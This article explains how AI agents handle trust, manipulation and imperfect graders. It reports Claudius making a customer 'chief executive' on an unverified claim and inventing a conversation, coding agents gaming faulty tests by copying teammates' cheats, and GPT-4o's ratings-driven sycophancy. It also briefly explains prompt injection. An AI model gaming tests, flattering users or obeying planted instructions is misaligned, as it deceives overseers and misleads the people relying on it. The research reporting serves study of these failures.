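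Anthropic counts the compulsory research among the most effective changes. It raised prices and lengthened waits, but made the quotes more realistic. The rule protects the shop without requiring Claudius to judge anyone's motives, because Claudius has to look up the cost no matter who is asking.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash. After Seymour arrived, the shop gave about 80 per cent fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole price instead of part of it. It turned down over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable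 despite Seymour's management.

It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and the employees were also getting tired of asking for deals.

An employee then tried another trick, proposing a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price was higher and the customer paying it if the price was lower. If the price doubled, the shop would owe $260, and Seymour's terms included no fee for taking that risk. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts.

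During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, an employee claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence. The employee then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had proposed it, and Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive. The people running the experiment had to give the job back to Seymour.

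### Who is giving the instructions?

A language model receives its owner's instructions, its customers' messages and the web pages it reads all as text. If it loses track of who wrote what, it may treat a sentence in a document as a request from its user and carry it out. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in material an agent is likely to read, which security researchers call prompt injection. An agent can make this mistake without having a good opinion of the attacker, because it only has to miss that the instructions didn't come from its user.

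Claudius made a related mistake when it accepted the supposed election result. No customer had the authority to appoint a chief executive, so the claim about the vote should not have mattered even if it had been true. The owner of such a shop could reserve certain decisions, but would then have to make them personally. Anthropic did this with purchases. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. Otherwise, the second phase added no new defences against manipulation.

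An agent can also weaken its owner's position when nobody is trying to trick it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment in which Claude agents traded with one another on behalf of employees, a buying agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned that its human had allowed it to spend up to $5. A seller who wanted the best price would then know to ask for $5.

### Splitting a restaurant bill

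In a game with fixed payoffs, researchers can compare what an agent thinks of its partners with how it treats them. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games, each with five agents and ten rounds. In every round, the agents wrote private plans, announced what they would do, and then chose actions that did not have to match their announcements. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated one another from 1 (will definitely defect or lie) to 5 (reliably follows through).

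In one game, five diners agree to split the bill equally. An expensive dish costs 8 and is worth 10 to the person who eats it, while a cheap dish costs 2 and is worth 5. A diner who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gets 5 more in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, but pays only a fifth of the increase, 1.2. The diner therefore gains 3.8 by switching, whatever the others order, and each of the other four loses 1.2.

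| Orders | Each cheap diner gets | Each expensive diner gets |
|---|---|---|
| All five cheap | 3.00 | |
| Four cheap, one expensive | 1.80 | 6.80 |
| One cheap, four expensive | −1.80 | 3.20 |
| All five expensive | | 2.00 |

A single Llama agent averaged 0.82 per round at a table with four GPT agents, which averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, Llama averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. These gaps grew when Llama announced last, after hearing the others. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. If so, Llama would order the cheap dish because the others had promised to, and end up paying for a share of their expensive ones.

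But Llama's ratings suggest that it didn't believe the GPT agents. It gave them between 1.2 and 1.8 on average, where 2 meant "probably untrustworthy". Its average payoff of 0.82 implies that it still cooperated with them, by ordering the cheap dish, in about 31 per cent of rounds. This assumes that the other four always ordered the expensive dish, in which case Llama got 2 when it did the same and −1.8 when it ordered the cheap one. On that assumption, the GPT agents should average 2.37, which is what they got.

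Even complete trust would not explain this, because a diner earns 3.8 more from the expensive dish whether or not the others keep their word. A diner who orders the cheap dish gives up money for the group. Trust may affect how willing Llama is to do so. Llama rated the Claude agents higher, at about 2 in the early rounds and above 3 later, and by the same calculation it ordered the cheap dish in about 52 per cent of rounds with them.

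Llama agents did not always earn less than their partners. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llamas averaged 4.38 and the GPT agents 1.53. Two Llamas playing with three Claude agents still earned much less than the Claude agents. If Llama simply believed announcements, adding a second Llama should not have reversed the result with GPT.

The ratings also had little to do with how well the agents treated one another. GPT and Claude agents playing together learned to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive dish. Their ratings of each other rose to about 4, but they kept earning 2 each when they could have earned 3. Groups of five Llamas usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They rated one another barely above 1 but earned 2.99. An agent can therefore be right to believe that its partners keep their word and still have no reason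 to expect help from them.

### Spotting the saboteur and losing the deal

Agents that correctly identify an enemy may still fail to deal with it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate the terms of a project by choosing one of four options on each of five issues. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent was secretly trying to make the talks fail and had to disguise its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. In every game, several of the 1,024 possible deals were acceptable to all four honest agents, who could pass any of them without the saboteur's vote.

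The same five parties played 20 games in a row, each with up to 15 rounds of proposals and votes. After each game, the agents updated a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, and they carried only these scores into the next game. The researchers tried three ways of producing the scores and focused on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

By the fifth game in the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments. They also accepted far fewer of its proposals than of one another's. Yet none of the groups that received only the scores reached significantly more deals than groups that received no scores. Between 47 and 64.5 per cent of the score-only groups' games ended with no deal.

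A deal can survive only one vote against it, so once the saboteur rejects it, any honest agent can block it alone. Some of the honest agents had instructions to hold out for more than the minimum they could accept. In the setting with two such agents, a common failure was that one of them joined the saboteur in rejecting a proposal that met every honest party's minimum. This happened in about 90 per cent of the failed games with Gemini and up to 48 per cent of those with Grok. The agent casting the deciding vote usually knew who the saboteur was, but in its private reasoning it recognised only 0.8 per cent of the time that the saboteur's rejection had made its own vote decisive.

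Suppose a hard bargainer values the deal on offer at 77 and no deal at 67, and hopes for a deal worth 92. Holding out is worthwhile only if the chance of getting the better deal is above 40 per cent. Because the saboteur votes against every proposal, all three of the other honest agents would have to accept terms that suit the hard bargainer even better. The agents in this experiment were suspicious enough of the saboteur, but they wrongly counted on better offers, and enough votes to pass them, in the remaining rounds.

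The researchers then gave Grok the scores it had already produced, along with instructions on how to use them when proposing and voting. These are the shares of games that ended in a deal in the setting with one hard bargainer:

| How the agents scored one another | Scores only | Same scores, with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A formula applied to counts of good and bad behaviour | 35.5% | 66.0% |
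| A fixed list of five measures | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| The model's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

Without any scores, 45.5 per cent of these games ended in a deal. When the agents had the instructions but every score stayed at 0.5, 49 per cent did, so the agents needed informative scores as well as the instructions. The gains were smaller and statistically uncertain in the setting with two hard bargainers.

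The instructions made no significant difference to Gemini, even though it was the better of the two at identifying the saboteur when it used its own criteria. In most cases where a Gemini agent cast the deciding vote against a good deal, it ignored or set aside the trust scores in its reasoning.

### Belief, obedience or poor bargaining

An agent may accept a bad deal because it believes something false about the other party, because its training or instructions encourage it to accept, or because it failed to work out what the deal is worth. These causes need different remedies, and most experiments don't separate them well.

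*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents playing a game called the Stag Hunt. In the version examined most closely, five agents speak in turn and each chooses Stag or Hare. An agent that chooses Stag scores 4 if at least three agents choose it and 0 otherwise, while one that chooses Hare always scores 2. The researchers secretly marked some agents as corrupted. Whenever one of these agents chose, the simulator reversed its choice, showed the reversed choice to the others with a made-up justification, and used it to decide the result.

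The hunt succeeded 97 per cent of the time with one corrupted agent and 12 per cent with four. The simulator caused most of this drop by reversing agents' choices, rather than the agents ceasing to cooperate. If all five agents choose Stag and the simulator reverses four of those choices, only one Stag remains and the hunt fails. The agents' original choices would have been enough for success 78 per cent of the time.

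The honest agents may still have been too trusting. In groups with four corrupted agents out of five, the honest one averaged 1.44 per turn, less than the 2 it could have got by always choosing Hare. But an agent that kept choosing Stag may have been following its instructions. Every agent was told that its goal was to help the group coordinate on the best outcome, and none was warned that anyone's choice might change. The games also lasted at most four rounds, which left little time to learn.

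In Sarker and colleagues' games without trust scores, groups of GPT-5.4 Mini agents nearly always reached a deal. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, at least one agent accepted less than it would have received with no deal in about 68 per cent of these deals. With reasoning switched on, the share was about 15 per cent. The agents had the same information about one another in both cases, so most of the bad deals probably came from failing to check the numbers.

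Claudius's discounts look more like trained compliance than misplaced trust. It agreed that they made no sense but soon offered them again, so a more accurate opinion of its customers would probably not have stopped it. The supposed election is a better example of a false belief. Claudius also sometimes distrusted the wrong people. It once invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and when a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another company to restock the shop.

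Researchers could test these explanations by asking the agent, before it replies, how likely a customer's claim is to be true and what granting the request would cost. If it answers accurately and still grants the request, the problem is compliance, and a firm limit on what it may give away should help more than better information about customers. The test assumes that asking doesn't make the agent more careful.

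### The cost of checking everyone

Checking everything a partner says protects an agent, but it takes time and money. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how often an agent pays to check a partner's work. In its game, four agents must give a four-part password to escape a room, and each knows one part. An agent can pay a coin to check another part, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random.

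Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth was a program whose reliability Chen controlled. The comparison was with a version of the same model that remembered nothing from earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game:

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always reliable | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
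| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four more capable models checked a reliable partner's team 60 to 85 per cent less often than they checked strangers. After an early mistake, GPT-5.1 aimed almost half of its checks at the partner that had made it, compared with 7 per cent when it had no memory. The Claude models instead spread their checks over the whole team, including agents that had never been wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 per cent of its checks at a partner that had failed twice in a row, but 24 per cent at one whose two failures were far apart.

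Gemini 2.5 Flash, which kept checking nearly as much as before, had the worst score in every scenario with an unreliable partner. The penalty for failing to volunteer caused 99 per cent of its agents' deaths, and hardly any died from trusting a wrong answer. This penalty is specific to Chen's game, and an agent that reviews contracts with no deadline could work much more slowly without being penalised. Even in this game, no single level of trust was best in every scenario.

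Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios for *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* to find out how much checking is worthwhile, and tested seven models on them. In each scenario, an agent makes three decisions, choosing each time whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. The agent knows all the costs and the rules that govern the partner's reliability, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

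A check is worth buying only if its result could change a later decision and the expected saving exceeds the fee. In one scenario, an archive team can test a junior source for 0.30, but the result reduces expected losses by only about 0.05. Six of the seven models bought the test, which raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. In 32 scenarios where not testing was best, Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 needless tests would have been useless even if they had been free.

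Models that bought too many tests could still miss a cheaper way to learn. In another scenario, two advisers each recommend a route. Reserving both routes costs slightly less at first than relying on one adviser, but it shows only whether at least one route worked, not whose advice was good. Relying on one adviser therefore has a lower expected total cost, 8.681 compared with 9.282 for reserving both. In 14 of 15 scenarios where a small initial cost bought useful experience this way, Claude Sonnet 5 took the immediate saving. But when Chu and Huang offered similar information as a separate audit in seven matched cases, the model bought the audit every time.

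GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 314 of the 324 scenarios, while the other models did so in 56.5 to 81.5 per cent. Several of the others responded to evidence in the right direction but paid for too much protection. In one scenario, an agent should keep its ordinary contract if its partner succeeds and switch to a pay-for-performance contract if the partner fails. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the pay-for-performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guarantee after a failure.

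In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also told the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states, so they no longer had to estimate its reliability. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six and made three new ones.

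## Optimising against a grader whose mistakes look like good news

Having people rate every answer a language model writes during training would be too slow and expensive. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, and use it as an automatic grader. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

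A reward model underrates some answers and overrates others, and its designers may have no reason to expect its errors to be favourable overall. But an agent that searches for high scores finds the overrated answers and passes over the underrated ones. Because it picks the highest score, it acts as though a surprisingly high score were always good news, even though that assumption isn't written into its code.

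### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten answers are all worth exactly 0, and a grader scores each one with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. With 100 answers the highest averages 2.51, and with 1,000 it averages 3.24. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses the standard result that the highest of N such scores averages at most √(2 log N), which grows slowly but without limit. Decision theorists call the gap between the top answer's score and its true value the optimizer's curse.

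The curse does no harm here because all the answers are equally good. It can also be harmless when they differ. If true worth follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and the noise is just as variable, an answer is worth half its score on average. The best-scoring of 100 answers scores 3.55 on average and is worth 1.77. An agent that believes the score expects twice what it gets, but it has still made the best choice available, because halving every score would not change their order. Searching further also helps, since the best-scoring of 1,000 answers is worth 2.29 on average.

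The problem arises when the grader is less accurate about some answers than others. Suppose one answer in ten is of an unusual kind that is always worth −1, and the grader's scores for these answers have a standard deviation of 3. The other nine vary in worth with a standard deviation of 1, and the grader scores them exactly.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average true worth | How often an unusual answer wins |
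|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 21% |
| 100 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | −1.0 | nearly always |

The agent finds better answers if it searches a little, but if it searches a lot, it finds the ones the grader overrates most. With 1,000 answers, it would do better to pick one at random, even though the score keeps rising as it searches. The agent favours answers where the grader's errors vary widely, just as the bandit player in a friendly environment favoured the most variable arm, because only the upper end of the spread affects the choice.

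### Over-optimisation, measured

Best-of-n sampling means generating n answers and picking the one that scores highest. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as n grows. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those comparisons. They then optimised against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure how good the answers really were.

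The gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curves, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original language model. Their distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. The curves that fitted were

gold score = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

gold score = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

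Independent noise would make the gold score fall short of the reward model's score, but would not make the gold score decline. Gao and colleagues think the decline came mostly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models and more data both reduced the problem.

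Their study left open how far to optimise for a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simple model of the problem the gain in true worth is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread in the answers' true worth, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The formula contains two limits. The first is that a model that stays within K of the original can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K answers. The second is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data contain no information about the rest. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation gains little. Leaving p aside, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by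 only 41 per cent.

In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), and they tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score at each M closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M itself fitted about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. They also used the gold model to find the best n. A developer without one would need new human ratings to know when to stop increasing n.

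Their proof also shows how to avoid the curse, at least in principle. If the grader scores each answer at its expected value given all the comparisons, the winner's value will, on average, equal its score. In the example with the unusual answers, this grader would score every one of them at −1. But calculating that score requires information about how unusual answers tend to turn out, and a reward model's training data contains few of them.

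### A low average error is not enough

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarises proofs about when a reward model with a very small average error is safe to optimise against. If the training data cover every possible action, some average error is always small enough to guarantee a good policy. But the rarer the least common action is, the smaller the error must be, and in a realistic task some actions hardly appear at all.

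Whatever nonzero average error we allow a reward model, optimising against it can produce a bad policy if that policy's actions are rare enough in the training data. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, and one training example in 10,000 is a harmful answer with every space replaced by a cat emoji. If a reward model scores these answers 2 instead of 0 and scores everything else correctly, its average error is only 0.0002. But the policy that maximises its score always writes these answers.

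Collecting more examples of that style would fix the problem for that style. But if there are 10,000 separate harmful styles, at least one must make up no more than one ten-thousandth of the data, however developers collect it. Lukas reports that no distribution of training data is safe in such cases.

RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model, but the researchers prove that this doesn't remove the problem. If the original model gives an answer with probability q, a model that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of log(1/q) from the original. For a one-in-a-million answer, that is only 13.8. If the grader moderately overrates such an answer, the extra reward can outweigh the penalty, while the mistake adds almost nothing to the grader's average error because the original model gives that answer so rarely.

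These worst-case results show that a reward model with low error can have a disastrous optimum, but not that training is likely to produce such a model. Lukas says that deep learning often does better than the worst case. The gold-model experiments, in which the decline was gradual, are better evidence about what usually happens.

### Marking down the unfamiliar

One response is pessimism. Yu and colleagues lower the score of any answer that looks unfamiliar. They reverse random network distillation, so an answer gets a deduction instead of a bonus when one network copies another poorly on it.

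The network to copy is the first ten layers of the reward model, which turn a question and answer into a list of numbers. A second, simpler network learns to produce the same numbers, using only ordinary answers that the language model wrote to a set of training questions. No one has to rate these answers. When the system later chooses among N new answers, it picks the one with the highest

reward model's score − λ · (squared error of the copy).

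They tested this on a language model with 3 billion parameters. The second network trained on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other two test sets are harder, and BIG-Bench Hard is mostly not mathematics. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with deduction | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
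| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The deduction prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and much of it on BIG-Bench Hard. But on the two harder sets, the system did best when it picked the most familiar answer without using the reward model. The reward model apparently made the results worse there, and a developer who knew this would have left it out.

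Part of the gain also comes from filtering out badly formatted answers, which a few lines of ordinary code could do. The instructions required the final number in a particular format, and answers without it looked unfamiliar. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in the wrong format at or near the top of 1,000 candidates, and the deduction moved it to 996th place.

Accuracy depends on the amount of caution. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues varied λ from 0 (only the reward model) to 1 (only familiarity). Accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2 per cent at λ = 0, 72.5 at 0.2, 81.0 at 0.8 and 79.8 at 1. A more powerful copying network made the results slightly worse, because it learned to copy even on answers that should have counted as unfamiliar. Copying a random network, as the original curiosity method does, helped much less.

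The deduction penalises strange mistakes and strange successes alike. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers to choose from, taking 6 points off every unusual answer would raise the winner's average worth from −1.0 to about 3.1, but it would also reject an unusual answer that was truly worth 5. Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats plain best-of-n in a simplified setting where true quality depends only on the familiar features of an answer. That assumption rules out answers that are good because they are unusual, which is the case where caution would do harm. They make a similar criticism of an earlier method that keeps the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the original model's. They consider it too conservative because it rejects better answers that are only slightly unusual.

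### Seeking out the unfamiliar

A developer who can still collect ratings has a reason to do the opposite. In online RLHF, the language model writes new pairs of answers in every round, raters pick the better answer in each pair, and their choices improve the grader for the next round. If the grader overrates an unusual answer, the model produces it, the raters prefer something else, and the grader's score for it comes down. An underrated answer that the model never writes gets no such correction.

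Gao and colleagues estimate what fresh ratings are worth. If reinforcement learning covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their formula gives a final gold score of

d(α − β log d + β log k),

so k stages add βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Fresh ratings reduce only the part of the problem that β describes, and leave the disappointment from plain noise as it was.

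A model can take a long time to produce unusual answers by chance. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, therefore add a bonus for them, on the same principle as upper confidence bounds. The theory behind earlier bonuses of this kind was faulty. Those bonuses rewarded the grader for making a high score achievable, after subtracting the usual penalty for departing from the original model. With a KL penalty, the subtraction cancels the bonus, so the resulting policies are the same as with no bonus. With several other penalties, the bonus favours answers that the original model already gives often. Some of the earlier methods worked in practice only because they used approximations that changed the formula.

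The simplest corrected bonus is minus the average probability that the model in training gives to answers drawn from the original model. The model increases this bonus by moving probability from common answers to rarer ones. Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to answers that raters rejected, so that it doesn't make the preferred answers less likely.

After three rounds with a model from the Llama family, three versions of the bonus raised the win rate against the starting model from 73.1 per cent to between 74.3 and 75.0. A separate test used mathematics problems that the model had failed to solve in two tries, and a program checked the answers. The share of test problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 56.9 per cent to between 61.9 and 62.8. In the first experiment, another reward model stood in for the human raters. It could correct mistakes that only the first grader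 made, but the result is weak evidence of whether people would catch them.

### When to be cautious and when to be curious

Whether caution or curiosity is right depends on what happens after the choice. Suppose an unusual style of answer has a 5 per cent chance of being better than the ordinary style by 1 point, and is otherwise worse by 1 point. Using it once, for a customer, loses 0.9 on average. Now suppose a rater sees it first, and the model uses it for the next 1,000 answers only if the rater prefers it. The single trial then gains

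0.05 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 1 ≈ 49.

If the rater wrongly prefers the worse style one time in ten, the average gain of 49 becomes a loss of about 46. The trial is worthwhile only if that error rate is below about 5 per cent.

Optimism is justified when someone will rate the answer before anybody relies on it, the rater can recognise the grader's mistakes, the correction reaches the grader, and a bad trial does no lasting harm. Enough later answers must also benefit to make the trial worthwhile. Pessimism is justified when the choice is final, the grader is unreliable on unfamiliar answers, and some familiar answer is good enough. If a choice is judged by its average result, and there are enough ratings to know how unusual answers turn out on average, the agent should use that average instead of either. A developer might sensibly use optimism during training and pessimism after release.

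Collecting new ratings doesn't correct a mistake that the raters share. If people reliably prefer answers that agree with them, each new round of ratings will favour those answers again.

### Cheats that spread between agents

Some graders are simple programs, and an agent can see exactly how to satisfy them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer it expected.

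There were 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total, counting each working session as an agent, and Vaid registered the predictions and analysis in advance. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label saying whether the system had accepted it. These are results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind about four fifths of the agents. They come from several experiments, so small differences mean little:

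| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record | 6% |
| No cheat, but a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no statement about acceptance | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted until an audit reversed the decision and penalised the teammate | 68% |
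| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected all but one of the 172 cheats it read, but a third of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. Agents copied cheats less often when the reviewer had rejected them, but they still cheated far more often than agents who had seen only honest work.

An obvious explanation is that agents cheat because they expect a lenient grader. The third row of the table is the best evidence for this. Those agents had seen nobody cheat, but a single sentence about how acceptance worked made them about seven times as likely to cheat. Agents who copied an accepted cheat also often cited the acceptance as their reason. The effect carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem had an empty record: 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with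 32 per cent of those that had not.

But leniency does not easily explain why some agents read that an audit had penalised their teammate and then did the same thing. Vaid suggests that agents also learn a method from the record, since honest code always failed and the teammate's code showed a way to pass. In networks of 256 agents, where no work carried a label, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Seeing six honest teammates fail also raised cheating, from 0 to 14 per cent, even though these agents had seen no examples of cheating.

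The two explanations are hard to separate here because an agent could run the visible tests and see the cheat pass, so it might reasonably have expected acceptance whatever the label on a teammate's work. A cleaner experiment would show every agent the same cheat and vary only the announced chance of a hidden audit. If cheating fell steadily as audits became more likely, expectations about the grader would explain much of it.

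Some agents may not have been thinking about leniency. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. An agent that was only trying to get past a weak grader would have little reason to copy less because of the note. Perhaps some agents had taken the faulty test, and its acceptance of a teammate's code, as a sign of what the owner wanted.

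Not every model behaves this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied or removed the cheat. This informal test by one engineer agrees with Vaid's result for Claude but provides little evidence about the other models.

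A stricter grader would therefore help, but would not be enough for the models that copied rejected cheats. The timing of warnings mattered too. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82 per cent did if it was already marked as accepted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar problem among agents proving theorems, whose shared library automatically stored every proof the checker accepted, including fraudulent ones.

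Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before then. The hidden tests have to be right where the visible ones are wrong, so someone still has to build a better grader. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might take less work, but Vaid has not yet tested whether that stops them from spreading.

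## Chatbots trained to please the people who rate them

Hidden tests can expose cheating in code, but no such test exists for most of what people ask a chatbot, so developers rely heavily on people's ratings of its answers. People often like answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can make a chatbot sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

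OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and the company reports no experiment that removed one change at a time.

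User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The model did well on offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, so the trial favored much the same behavior as the training had. If users gave a thumbs-up to flattery, the model would learn to flatter, and the flattery would then help it pass the trial.

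Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. In its second account, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when trial results look good.

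Ratings of another chatbot show a similar pattern. *When AI Colludes* describes an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Among the conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up than usual. However, people who leave ratings are not typical users, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone was misled.

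### Effects on users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported the largest experiments on personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

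They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, everyone rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how the ratings of people who received the sycophantic replies differed from the others':

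| Experiment | People | "I was in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person, participants apologised or admitted fault 75 per cent of the time after a disapproving reply and 50 per cent of the time after a sycophantic one. Neither the tone of the reply nor the label significantly changed the effects in the table. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better, and were more inclined to use the same adviser again after receiving one.

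These experiments had no neutral condition and no group that decided without advice. They therefore show that endorsement and disapproval have different effects, but not whether a flattering chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who received no advice. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each decision, they said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

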